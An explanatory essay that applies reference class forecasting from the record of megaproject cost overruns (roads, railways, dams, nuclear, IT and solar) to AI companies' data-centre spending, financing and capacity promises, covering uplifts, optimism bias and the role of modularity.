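# Forecasting AI investment from the record of megaprojects

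## What AI companies have promised, and what an outside view is

A megaproject is a very large and complex project, such as a railway, nuclear power station or space programme, that usually costs a billion dollars or more and takes years to build. Planners have mostly underestimated how much megaprojects would cost and how long they would take, and overestimated how much people would use them. In 2004 the British government decided to correct the cost estimates of large transport projects using the record of finished ones. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes this first use of the method, which is called reference class forecasting.

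AI companies now build on a similar scale, and they too publish plans for what their spending will earn, when their computing capacity will start running, and what their models will be able to do. The question is whether the record of earlier megaprojects gives a useful starting estimate of how far off those plans will be.

### The build-out and who pays for it

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex), meaning long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their spending forecasts for all of 2026 add up to $720–740 billion. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centres.

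The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks sites through satellite images and permits, covered 99 AI data centres in late November 2026. Together they could draw 20.4 GW, of which 15.7 GW was for computing equipment and the rest for cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. *Datacenters 2027*, an analysts' newsletter (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), put the capacity under construction in October at 60 GW.

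A gigawatt data centre consists of a building, a power supply, a cooling system and many chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of a 1 GW campus at about $41 billion. An earlier draft by Van Nieuwerburgh breaks down the cost of a 200 MW campus. Five of those would cost about $11 billion for buildings, $2 billion for substations and grid connections, and $28 billion for computing equipment.

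The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. A gigawatt could supply roughly ten thousand of these Nvidia racks. Fans cannot carry away the heat from such a rack. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and large chillers release the heat outdoors. Power comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators in reserve. The plans for one of the data centres serving the AI company Anthropic include 238 diesel generators.

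Computing equipment is the most expensive part of the site and also ages fastest. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty. The total cost of a site therefore depends heavily on how long the computing equipment stays useful. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW data centre, owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year, rising to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

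The hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all of this out of their own income. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of five of them (Oracle is the fifth) to exceed the cash from their operations in 2026 for the first time. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

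The hyperscalers fill the gap by borrowing. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), they issued over $100 billion of bonds in 2025. They also finance data centres through separate companies, in which they usually hold only a minority stake. Such a company borrows from private lenders to build a data centre, and the hyperscaler's rent repays the debt. Most of that debt never appears on the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Meta, for instance, owns a fifth of each of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

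Younger AI companies rely even more on lenders. Anthropic announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan. If plans like these fall short, lenders will share the losses with shareholders.

### Three kinds of promise

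The promises that support this spending fall into three kinds, and an outsider has to check each in a different way.

Some promises concern returns. In late October 2026 Amazon told investors that its cloud division, AWS, could become "a trillion-dollar revenue business in the next five to 10 years". The statement gives an amount and a time frame, but only for revenue. Investors' returns also depend on what the computing capacity costs and how many years it earns money before newer chips displace it.

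Other promises concern when capacity will start running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) records that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, projected it would build its Colossus 2 site in Memphis in just 12 months. The November 2025 announcement also gives Epoch AI's own forecast that five American sites would pass 1 GW, each in a specific month between January and July 2026. Dates like these are the easiest claims to check, because cooling equipment is visible from space.

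The third kind of promise is about what models will do, and by when. In October 2026 Meta said it expected to make Muse, its AI model, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Strictly, this is a promise about the price of an ability the model already has. A promise that a model will do something new by a given date is harder to test, because people first have to agree on what would count as doing it.

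### The inside view and the outside view

Each promise starts from the company's own plan. Flyvbjerg retells a story by Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, about the weakness of such forecasts.

Kahneman belonged to a team of academics and teachers who were writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long similar teams at the same stage had needed to finish. The expert said that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also judged the present team slightly below average.

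The team carried on regardless. It finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

The expert had written down an estimate like everyone else, and so made two forecasts of the same project within minutes. For the first, the expert considered what work remained, who would do it and what might get in the way. This is the inside view. For the second, the expert ignored those details and looked at what had happened to similar projects. This is the outside view, and it was far closer to the truth. The most pessimistic of the written estimates was two and a half years, while the fastest comparable team had taken seven. Nobody's estimate allowed for the team giving up, as two in five comparable teams had done.

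One anecdote proves little, and the expert was relying on memory rather than a count, but there is some experimental support. New college students who rated their future performance against others in their subject expected, on average, to do better than 84% of them. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. These students were still overconfident, but their expectations were 20% lower.

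Six terms follow from the story and recur throughout the subject. A reference class is a set of finished projects similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to serve as a guide, like the teams the expert remembered. Sometimes no close match exists. Nobody has built a fleet of fusion power plants, so Britain's STEP fusion programme has assembled a mixed class of nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) calls this the only practical option at present, but cautions that patterns of risk may not carry over well from one field to another.

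A base rate is how often something happened in the reference class, or to what extent. For the curriculum teams, the base rate of giving up was 40%.

Optimism bias is the sincere tendency to underestimate costs and completion times and to overestimate benefits. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives the example of psychology students who gave "realistic" dates for finishing a thesis. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

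Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval, money or position. The Sydney Opera House is the standard example. Its first budget, seven million Australian dollars, was set for political reasons, to secure approval before an election, and the building cost 102 million. The architect's son later said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one, that the true overrun was about 100%, and that "the rest was politics". He was defending his father, and his division may be too neat, but it shows how an overrun can come partly from honest error and partly from deliberate understatement.

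The distinction between optimism and deliberate misstatement matters for company promises, because Flyvbjerg argues that misstatement explains more of the error in forecasts where competition for money is fierce. A forecaster who works from past outcomes does not have to decide how much each contributed, since those outcomes include the effects of both.

An uplift is the percentage added to an estimate so that the chance of exceeding it falls to a chosen level. Suppose half of all comparable tunnels had cost at least 30% more than their estimates. Adding 30% to the estimate for a new tunnel would leave an even chance of exceeding the new total, and a cautious lender would want to add more. An allowance that is not based on past projects can be badly wrong. In 1987 Eurotunnel told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the Channel tunnel cost twice its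 forecast.

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. According to figures by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of IT projects overrun their budgets by more than 50%, and those projects overrun by 447% on average. That minority alone adds about 80 percentage points to the average overrun of all IT projects, so a budget based on the typical project leaves out most of the risk.

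### The argument

The case for applying this method to AI rests on three premises.

The first is that large projects miss their plans by a measurable amount. Correcting a date requires knowing the size of the usual miss, and that size needs to hold fairly steady over time. Flyvbjerg reports that cost forecasts for transport projects did not become more accurate over the 70 years for which data exist. The largest body of such figures covers roads, railways and bridges. Nuclear plants, IT systems and solar farms test whether the size of the miss depends on what people build, and Apollo, the Space Shuttle and SpaceX test whether it depends on who builds it and under what pressure.

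The second premise is that the AI build-out belongs with these projects, as its size suggests. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, American railway investment averaged about 2.4% of GDP between 1865 and 1890, the interstate highways about 1.6% between 1956 and 1973, electrification about 1.1% between 1905 and 1925, and the telecoms and fibre boom about 0.8% between 1996 and 2003. For AI, Van Nieuwerburgh's later draft projects 3.6% a year over 2025–2032. But that projection assumes that builders will complete 183 GW in the United States by 2032, which is part of what is in doubt. Spending so far is lower, at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

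AI may also be a different sort of project, because two-thirds of the money goes into computing equipment, which factories make in identical units, whereas a tunnel or a reactor is often designed for a single site. Engineers call the first kind of work modular and the second bespoke. Solar farms are also modular, so their record is directly relevant here. The British railways of the 1840s and the American fibre networks of the 1990s are relevant to a separate question, which is what investors earn when many companies build at once for demand that nobody has yet seen.

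The third premise is that using the megaproject record to correct AI companies' plans would make them more accurate. Even a well-chosen reference class can mislead about a single new case. Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent, and that the right class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. One can test the premise on AI's short history, which includes the American data centres due in 2025 and 2026, the Stargate and Colossus building programmes, the forecasts of AI revenue and capital spending, and the dates that companies gave for driverless cars and for the abilities of language models. In each case one can compare both the company's original plan and the corrected plan with what happened.

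## Roads, railways and bridges: how overruns are measured and corrected for

The best measurements of how far large projects miss their plans come from transport. Earlier researchers had compared estimated and actual costs in small samples and reached opposite conclusions. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) gathered 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects from 20 countries, worth $90 billion, a large enough sample to test whether planners erred mainly in one direction.

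### How far costs exceeded the estimates

For each project, the three researchers compared the budget at the time of the decision to build with the actual construction cost at completion. They removed inflation and expressed the difference as a percentage of the budget. Costs exceeded the budget in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28%, but individual projects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Rail projects overran by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%.

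Overruns in Europe and North America did not differ significantly. Projects in the remaining countries (ten developing nations and Japan) overran by 65% on average. Overruns showed no significant trend over 70 years among the 111 projects with a known decision year, and a test of 246 projects by year of completion gave the same result. A sample of that size could miss a small improvement, though probably not a large one.

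The percentages leave out interest, operation and maintenance, because comparable figures are hard to find. This can matter a good deal when a project is financed with borrowed money. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, puts the Channel tunnel's overrun at 80% for construction costs and 140% for financing costs.

Later samples are larger and show similar overruns. A public inquiry into Muskrat Falls, a Canadian hydroelectric project, asked two Oxford researchers to compare the project's record with those of others. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, found average cost overruns of 41% for 308 rail projects, 38% for 56 tunnels, 32% for 51 bridges and 24% for 963 roads.

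They also measured delay between the decision to build and the start of operations. Rail projects took 48% longer than planned on average, and roads, bridges and tunnels took 20% to 23% longer. According to Flyvbjerg's 2005 paper, each year of delay adds 4.64 percentage points to the construction cost overrun, or about $370 million on an $8 billion project.

### The dispute over the starting estimate

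These figures depend on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Estimates usually get closer to the final cost as engineers refine the design, so promoters complain that an early budget is an unfair standard. They add that the project itself often changes. After approving the Blue Line light railway, for example, Los Angeles added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, so the final cost included work that was not in the budget. In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui made both arguments against Flyvbjerg's findings.

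Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already answered the complaint about early budgets in 2002. They argued that legislators and investors decide using the estimate they have at the time, so they need that estimate to be accurate. On changes of scope, they replied that promoters often leave out safety or environmental work they will have to do anyway, because a cheaper project is easier to approve. Adding that work later shows that the first budget was too low. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), replying to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, insisted on one consistent definition of overrun. Flyvbjerg and Budzier treat scope change as an intermediate step. Planners underestimate the scope, so it grows during construction and raises the cost.

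*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) gives a rough idea of how much an overrun depends on the estimate it is measured from. It covers 25 road projects, with estimates from three stages of planning for most of them. The average overrun was 11% measured from the earliest stage, 6% from the middle stage, and minus 1% from the last stage, when the legislature's finance committee approves the money.

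In this sample, the choice of baseline accounts for the entire average overrun. The reason to measure from the earliest stage is that the government rarely abandons a project after it, so the real decision comes long before the formal vote. No single baseline is correct for everyone, since a lender who joins when contracts are ready faces a smaller cost risk than someone who relies on the first announcement.

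Estimates of completion dates improved less. Projects took 58% longer than the plan made at the earliest stage and 18% longer than the plan made at the last, and nine in ten finished later than that last plan.

### Forecasts of use

A project's business case depends on demand as well as cost. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecast and actual traffic in the first year of operation for 27 rail and 183 road projects. Rail lines carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast on average, and more than nine in ten fell short. That average excludes two German lines treated as outliers; with them, the shortfall is 40%.

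The planners of Bangkok's Skytrain, an elevated city railway, forecast two and a half times as many passengers as came. As a result, the operator runs shortened trains along platforms that are too long for them and keeps spare trains in the depot.

Road traffic was 9.5% above forecast on average, and half of the forecasts were more than 20% too high or too low. In Denmark, traffic fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the fall were permanent. Traffic then recovered, and the average error in Danish road forecasts grew from 3% in the late 1970s to 55% in the late 1980s.

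Rail planners usually underestimated costs and overestimated ridership. On the twelve urban railways for which Flyvbjerg had figures for both, construction cost 40% more than planned and ridership was 48% lower, so the construction cost per passenger was about 2.7 times what the plans implied.

### Whether the average project still pays

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) extends the comparison of costs and use to a much larger sample. The sample covers 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, the oldest from 1927, according to Saïd Business School's *Research finds cost benefit analysis public investments are highly inaccurate and biased*. For the 1,603 investments with detailed results, actual cost averaged 1.43 times the forecast and first-year use averaged 0.83 times.

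Dividing the ratio of actual to forecast benefits (0.83) by the same ratio for costs (1.43) gives 0.58, so the average project delivered 58% of the benefit per dollar that its planners had promised. The planners therefore overstated the benefit-cost ratio by about 72%. Flyvbjerg and Bester put the overstatement at 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project.

Some scholars defend underestimation on the grounds that planners who knew the true difficulties would never begin, while those who do begin often solve the problems creatively and create benefits nobody had forecast. They call this the Hiding Hand. If it were common, large cost overruns should go together with benefits above forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester found instead that types of investment with large overruns also tended to have large shortfalls in benefits, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects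 history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). However, their data on benefits stop after the first year, so they could leave out gains that arrive slowly.

The underlying database now holds more than 16,000 projects, but it is not freely accessible, so outsiders have to rely largely on its owners' checks. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) reports one set of these checks and concludes that the pattern of cost overruns did not depend on the source of the data, the size or duration of projects, the period, or how projects were sorted into types.

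Timo Välilä, an economist at University College London and the European Investment Bank, accepts the forecast errors but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. Välilä (2024), *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, makes two objections, the first of which is that the database records construction cost and first-year use. These represent a project's lifetime costs and benefits only under strict conditions. For example, use would have to stay flat for decades, and any wider economic benefits would have to equal the cost of running the project.

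His other objection is that a project can be worse than its plan and still be worth building. To test this, he used the average errors, 1.43 and 0.83, to simulate the value of an average project over 25 years. He did not know how large the planned benefits were, so he assumed that planners expected first-year benefits of between 10% and 50% of the construction cost. He also varied the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits, between 4% and 10%. The average project had a positive value in 87.5% of 1,000 random combinations. For bus rapid transit, which had the worst errors but included only six projects, the figure was 51%.

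The 87.5% is a share of simulated combinations, not of real projects, and it depends heavily on the assumed benefits. At the middle of Välilä's ranges, planners expect benefits worth about three and a half times a project's cost, so the project can lose 42% of its promised return and still comfortably cover its cost. Välilä says large infrastructure may well have expected benefits, relative to cost, below the bottom of his range, and he leaves out operating costs.

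Part of his objection still holds. A project with average errors breaks even only if its planned benefits were at least 1.72 times its planned costs. Forecast errors alone therefore cannot show that a project was a mistake, because its plan may have had enough margin to absorb them.

### Why the estimates are low

Project managers usually blame cost overruns on bad luck, such as unexpected rock, bad weather or a change in safety rules. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reject this as a general explanation. Bad luck and honest mistakes should produce underestimates and overestimates about equally often, and forecasters should learn from them over time, but neither happened in the transport data.

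In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that lying best explained the low cost estimates. They doubted that optimism was the main cause, because a whole profession would have had to deceive itself for 70 years. By 2009 Flyvbjerg, writing with Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo, gave optimism a larger role. They expect optimism to be common where people get little feedback on their forecasts, and deception to be common where a promoter gains by misleading whoever pays. Weather forecasters get quick feedback and gain nothing by lying, and their forecasts are largely unbiased. Owners of small firms have nobody else to deceive, yet a third of them rate their success as certain, even though more than 80% of such ventures fail.

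The main statistical evidence for deception is that rail overruns are more than twice as large as road overruns. American cities compete for federal rail grants, so each has a reason to make its own railway look cheap and popular. States mostly receive road money by formula and have less to gain from a flattering estimate. But optimism could also explain the gap, because engineers build roads far more often than railways and so get more practice at estimating them.

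People's own statements are more direct evidence. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl collected the reasons managers or researchers gave for wrong traffic forecasts on 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was a main reason for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American officials, consultants and planners in the 1980s, and in case after case they told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy superiors. His sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

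Overruns can also come from how governments choose projects. They cannot build every project, and they tend to choose the ones that look best on paper. Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, argues that these are often the ones with the most underestimated costs and exaggerated benefits. He has deliberate distortion in mind, but this selection would produce overruns even if every estimate were honest and free of optimism.

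Suppose ten railways would each cost 100, and honest engineers estimate each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 20. The average of all ten estimates will be close to 100. If the government builds the three that look cheapest, their estimates will average about 79, so the three will overrun by about 27%.

This weakens the statistical case that the low estimates were lies. Selecting projects by estimated cost produces estimates that are too low on average, and the bias persists as engineers gain experience unless their random errors shrink. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues cited both the bias and its persistence as evidence against honest error, but selection would produce both. To separate the two causes, researchers would need the estimates for projects that were never built, and what those projects would have cost. Governments also consider more than estimated cost, so selection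 probably explains less of the overrun in practice than in this example.

Contractors' bids work the same way. The lowest bidder wins, and is typically the firm that most underestimated the work. If the contract lets the firm charge for changes later, it can recover the difference.

The cause matters for whether anyone will use a better forecast. A city that corrected its own rail estimate would lose the grant to a city that had not. Flyvbjerg therefore proposes financial as well as statistical remedies. He and his co-authors recommend that private investors put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. They do not claim that private projects are more accurate. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues had too few private projects to compare, and Eurotunnel, whose 10% allowance proved inadequate, was a private company selling shares.

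### The five steps and the formula

Governments use a three-step form of reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo set out a fuller, five-step form as follows.

1. Choose a reference class. It should be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new project.
2. Collect the outcomes of those projects and arrange them from lowest to highest.
3. Predict where the new project will fall among them, using what is known about it.
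4. Estimate how reliable such predictions are, as a correlation between 0 (predictions carry no information) and 1 (predictions match outcomes perfectly). The forecaster's own past predictions are the best guide.
5. Move the prediction toward the average of the class. The less reliable it is, the further it should move.

The last two steps amount to a formula, in which r is the correlation and the base rate is the average outcome in the class:

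corrected estimate = base rate + r × (plan − base rate)

Suppose a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, while comparable railways have cost $7 billion on average, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. The estimate depends heavily on r. It would be $7 billion if r were 0, $6.1 billion at 0.3, $4.3 billion at 0.9, and the planner's original $4 billion at 1. Planners seldom have a long enough record of their own predictions to calculate r, so they usually have to judge it by comparison with other kinds of forecast.

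The formula corrects for unreliable plans, but it does not fully correct for plans that all err in the same direction. Suppose railways in the class cost $7 billion on average and their plans averaged $4.9 billion, an overrun of 43%. A new railway with a typical plan of $4.9 billion should be expected to cost $7 billion, but the formula with an r of 0.6 gives only $5.7 billion. The planner is supposed to deal with this at the third step, by looking at the actual outcomes before making a prediction. Anyone who uses a company's published plan instead of that prediction will correct too little.

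### The British uplifts

The British government's version avoids this problem by working with overruns directly. For the Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi sorted finished projects into classes and ranked the projects in each class by the size of their overrun. They then found the uplift, the percentage added to the estimated cost, that would have covered the overruns of a given share of the projects.

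| Project type | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |

Take a metro line with an estimated cost of £300 million. With an uplift of 40%, the budget becomes £420 million, and the line has an even chance of exceeding it. Reducing the risk to 20% takes an uplift of 57% and a budget of £471 million. Reducing it to 10% takes 68% and £504 million. (Flyvbjerg gives £504 million for the 20% risk in his own example, but that figure matches the 68% uplift.)

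Bridges and tunnels show the effect of a fat tail. Half of them stayed within 23% of their estimates, but covering the next 30% of projects requires an uplift of 55%.

The acceptable risk of an overrun depends on who bears it. A ministry that funds many projects can offset an overrun on one against a saving on another, so a 50% risk may suit it. A company or city with a single project and no further money needs more protection. The Department for Transport usually accepts a 20% risk for large local schemes.

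An uplift treats the new project as typical of its class. Planners who think their project is better may use a lower figure only if they have evidence that they estimate more accurately than their colleagues did. The five-step formula can express the same idea. If planners expect a 10% overrun in a class where 40% is typical, and their judgements of this kind have a correlation of 0.2 with outcomes, the corrected overrun is 40 + 0.2 × (10 − 40), or 34%.

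The first practical use came in October 2004. The promoters of a second tram line in Edinburgh had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts and calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of overrun, and a budget of £400 million a 20% chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts are meant for projects with a finished business case, which the tram line did not yet have.

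### Whether the correction works in use

Denmark has made the method mandatory for large road and rail projects, and Britain has applied it to major transport schemes since 2004. The evidence that it improved results is weaker than this adoption suggests. In their Hong Kong paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that Britain cancelled some projects because of the method, and that projects with corrected budgets had smaller overruns than those with uncorrected budgets. They give no figures, and their support is a 2012 remark by a transport official, who said that costs were under control and that the added allowance had become "too high against the actual delivery".

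If the official was right, the uplifts had become outdated. Money held in one project's reserve cannot pay for another, and managers may spend a generous budget simply because they have it. The Hong Kong researchers found no strong sign of such spending, since half of the projects spent less than their early budgets. They suggest splitting the reserve so that a contract manager controls a small part, the project manager a further part, and the funder the rest.

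The Hong Kong study also tested the method on its own data. Its uplifts were 13% for a 50% chance of overrun and 44% for a 20% chance. For each of 18 projects, the researchers calculated the uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether they would have covered that project's overrun. The lower uplift was enough in 9 cases and the higher one in 14, close to the intended 50% and 80%.

This test is weaker than it appears, because if one removes a project from any group and compares it with the median of the rest, it will fall below that median about half the time. The test therefore shows only that the calculation is consistent. Testing whether past roads are a good guide to future ones would require projects that began after the researchers had fixed the uplifts.

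Flyvbjerg and Budzier described the Niagara tunnel in Ontario to the Muskrat Falls inquiry. Ontario Power Generation approved the tunnel in 2004 with a budget of C$985 million, including a contingency of C$112 million. It had used a risk analysis to set allowances for the tunnelling contract that were meant to give 90% certainty of meeting the targets. The boring machine then advanced about 6 metres a day instead of the planned 14.5. The tunnel cost C$1.5 billion and opened 42 months late.

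Without the contingency, the budget was C$873 million. The British uplift for a 20% risk of overrun would have raised that to about C$1.35 billion. The uplift excludes inflation and the result is still too low, but it is much closer to the actual cost than the company's own figure. The company had calculated its risks in detail, but from its own assumptions about the rock and the machine.

The Muskrat Falls report shows how much the correction depends on the choice of reference class, though it came after the overspending and so does not test the method. Among the 274 dams that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied, the median cost overrun was 32%. Only half of the 19 Canadian dams overran, against 78% elsewhere, so using them alone would put the uplift for an even chance of overrun near zero. The average overrun was 41% in Canada and 99% elsewhere, but with so few Canadian dams the difference was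 not statistically significant. Flyvbjerg and Budzier therefore recommended using every dam. A Canadian promoter could have argued for using only the Canadian dams, which would have removed most of the correction.

Other researchers have also had difficulty choosing comparison projects. *The C-BA method* (Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, 2025) reviews published criticisms of reference class forecasting. On one infrastructure project, experts let their own biases affect which comparison projects they picked. Another study compared ways of setting a contingency and found that reference class forecasting was the worst of them when the class was not specific enough.

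## Nuclear plants, IT systems and solar farms: why some project types overrun and others do not

Transport projects overran their budgets by 20% to 45% on average, depending on whether they were roads, bridges or railways. The differences are much larger across a wider range of projects. Nuclear plants have cost more than twice their estimates on average, while solar farms have almost exactly matched theirs. An AI data centre has something in common with both nuclear plants and solar farms, so its expected overrun depends on which it resembles more.

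### Overruns by type

Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) lists cost overruns for 25 types of project. They removed inflation and measured each overrun from the final business case, just before the go-ahead. They warn, in a passage quoted in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, that using an earlier baseline and including inflation could make the overruns several times higher. The average overrun across all types was 62%, according to strategy+business.

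Five of the types show the range. The last column gives the share of projects in the tail, which Flyvbjerg and Gardner define as an overrun of 50% or more.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share of projects in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

The IT average comes from Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*, and the tail shares for wind and solar come from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, which covers 11,011 projects. Nuclear waste stores had the largest average overrun, at 238%. *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, in Inside Climate News, gives average overruns of 75% for hydroelectric dams, 16% for fossil-fuel power plants and 8% for transmission lines.

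Some of these averages are based on few projects. The sample contains only 41 solar farms, one of them in the tail, and 84 wind farms, six of them in the tail. Of the 196 nuclear plants, 107 were in the tail.

Benjamin Sovacool led a separate study of energy projects that produced much the same ranking. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) gives average cost overruns of 102.5% for nuclear plants, 36.7% for dams and 5.2% for wind farms. Solar farms and transmission lines cost slightly less than planned. Nuclear plants opened 35 months late on average and dams 27 months late, while solar farms and transmission lines usually finished early or with little delay.

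The studies differ most on dams. Even Flyvbjerg's average overrun varies, from 75% in the book to 96% in the Muskrat Falls report by Flyvbjerg and Budzier, where the median was 32%. When a few dams cost many times their budgets, the average depends heavily on how many of them a sample includes.

The averages also don't show that overruns are normal for nuclear plants but less common, and often far larger, for IT projects. Nuclear plants in the tail overran by 204% on average, less than half the 447% for IT projects in the tail. Subtracting the tail from each average shows that the other 45% of nuclear plants still overran by about 17% on average, whereas the other 82% of IT projects came in about 9% under budget.

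### The case for repetition

Flyvbjerg and Gardner explain the ranking by how modular each type of project is. Solar farms are extremely modular because workers wire cells into panels, panels into arrays, and arrays into a farm of whatever size the owner wants.

Repetition gives people a chance to learn. A crew that installs thousands of solar panels discovers early which methods work and can use them for the rest of the job, much as SpaceX engineers learned by flying the same rocket many times. Nuclear engineers get few such chances because each plant takes many years, few companies have built several, and the design usually changes with the site. They also can't run a half-built reactor to see what fails. Builders often learn mainly that the work is harder than they thought, so costs rise as they gain experience, a pattern that operations researchers call negative learning.

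Small identical units also suit factory production, which continues in any weather and lets managers control quality more closely. Workers on the site then only have to assemble the parts.

A modular project can also earn money before it is complete. A solar developer can connect the first rows of panels while crews install the rest, or stop halfway and sell power from the panels already installed. A reactor that is 95% complete produces no electricity, so its owner has a strong reason to keep paying however far the cost has risen. This helps to explain extreme overruns as well as average ones.

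A project that takes longer is exposed to more outside shocks. Japan began building its Monju reactor in 1986 and finished in 1995, but a fire shut the plant within months. An attempted cover-up, legal challenges and maintenance failures delayed its return. The 2011 Fukushima disaster then turned the public against nuclear power, and the government, which had spent $12 billion on Monju by 2013, closed it for good in 2016.

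Projects can be more or less modular. The architects of the Empire State Building kept its floors as similar as they could, so construction crews repeated much the same work over 102 storeys. The building opened on schedule in 1931 and cost $41 million, against an estimate of $50 million.

### Nuclear costs against solar costs

The history of solar panels fits this explanation. Since the mid-1970s their price has fallen by more than 99% after inflation, and by roughly a fifth each time cumulative production doubled. American reactors completed in the 1980s, by contrast, cost several times as much per kilowatt as those begun in the late 1960s. Utilities ordered many different designs, and regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

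France is a better test of repetition, because it built reactors in series of nearly identical units. Calculations based on a 2012 report by the Cour des Comptes, the national audit office, show that cost fell by 16% on average between the first and last reactor of a series. The fall was 2% in a series of six reactors and 26% in a series of 18. But France also kept moving to larger and more complicated designs. Each change of design lost part of the saving, and cost per kilowatt rose over the programme as a whole.

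Newer French-designed reactors show a similar effect. The suppliers reported that their reactors at Taishan in China took 60% fewer engineering hours than the earlier one at Olkiluoto in Finland, and half as many months of civil works. Part of the difference may come from building in China, where costs are lower and companies had other reactors under construction.

People who think nuclear power can follow the solar pattern mainly cite South Korea. Its published costs fell over several decades as one state-owned industry repeated a few standard designs. Critics reply that the figures come from that industry and lack an independent audit, and that the comparison leaves out interest during construction, which grows quickly when a plant is late.

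The *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*, from Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, separates first-of-a-kind nuclear plants from later ones to measure the gain from repetition. Its schedule figures include only five first-of-a-kind plants, too few for a reliable comparison.

### Other explanations for the ranking

The evidence for modularity is weaker than the ranking suggests, because nobody measured modularity before looking at the overruns. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* contains no modularity score and gives the label "modular natives" to the four types with the smallest overruns: solar farms, transmission lines, wind farms and pipelines. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's list of types without fat tails adds fossil-fuel plants and roads but leaves out pipelines. They count a coal plant as modular because a few factory-built parts boil water and turn a turbine,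 but much of a nuclear plant does the same.

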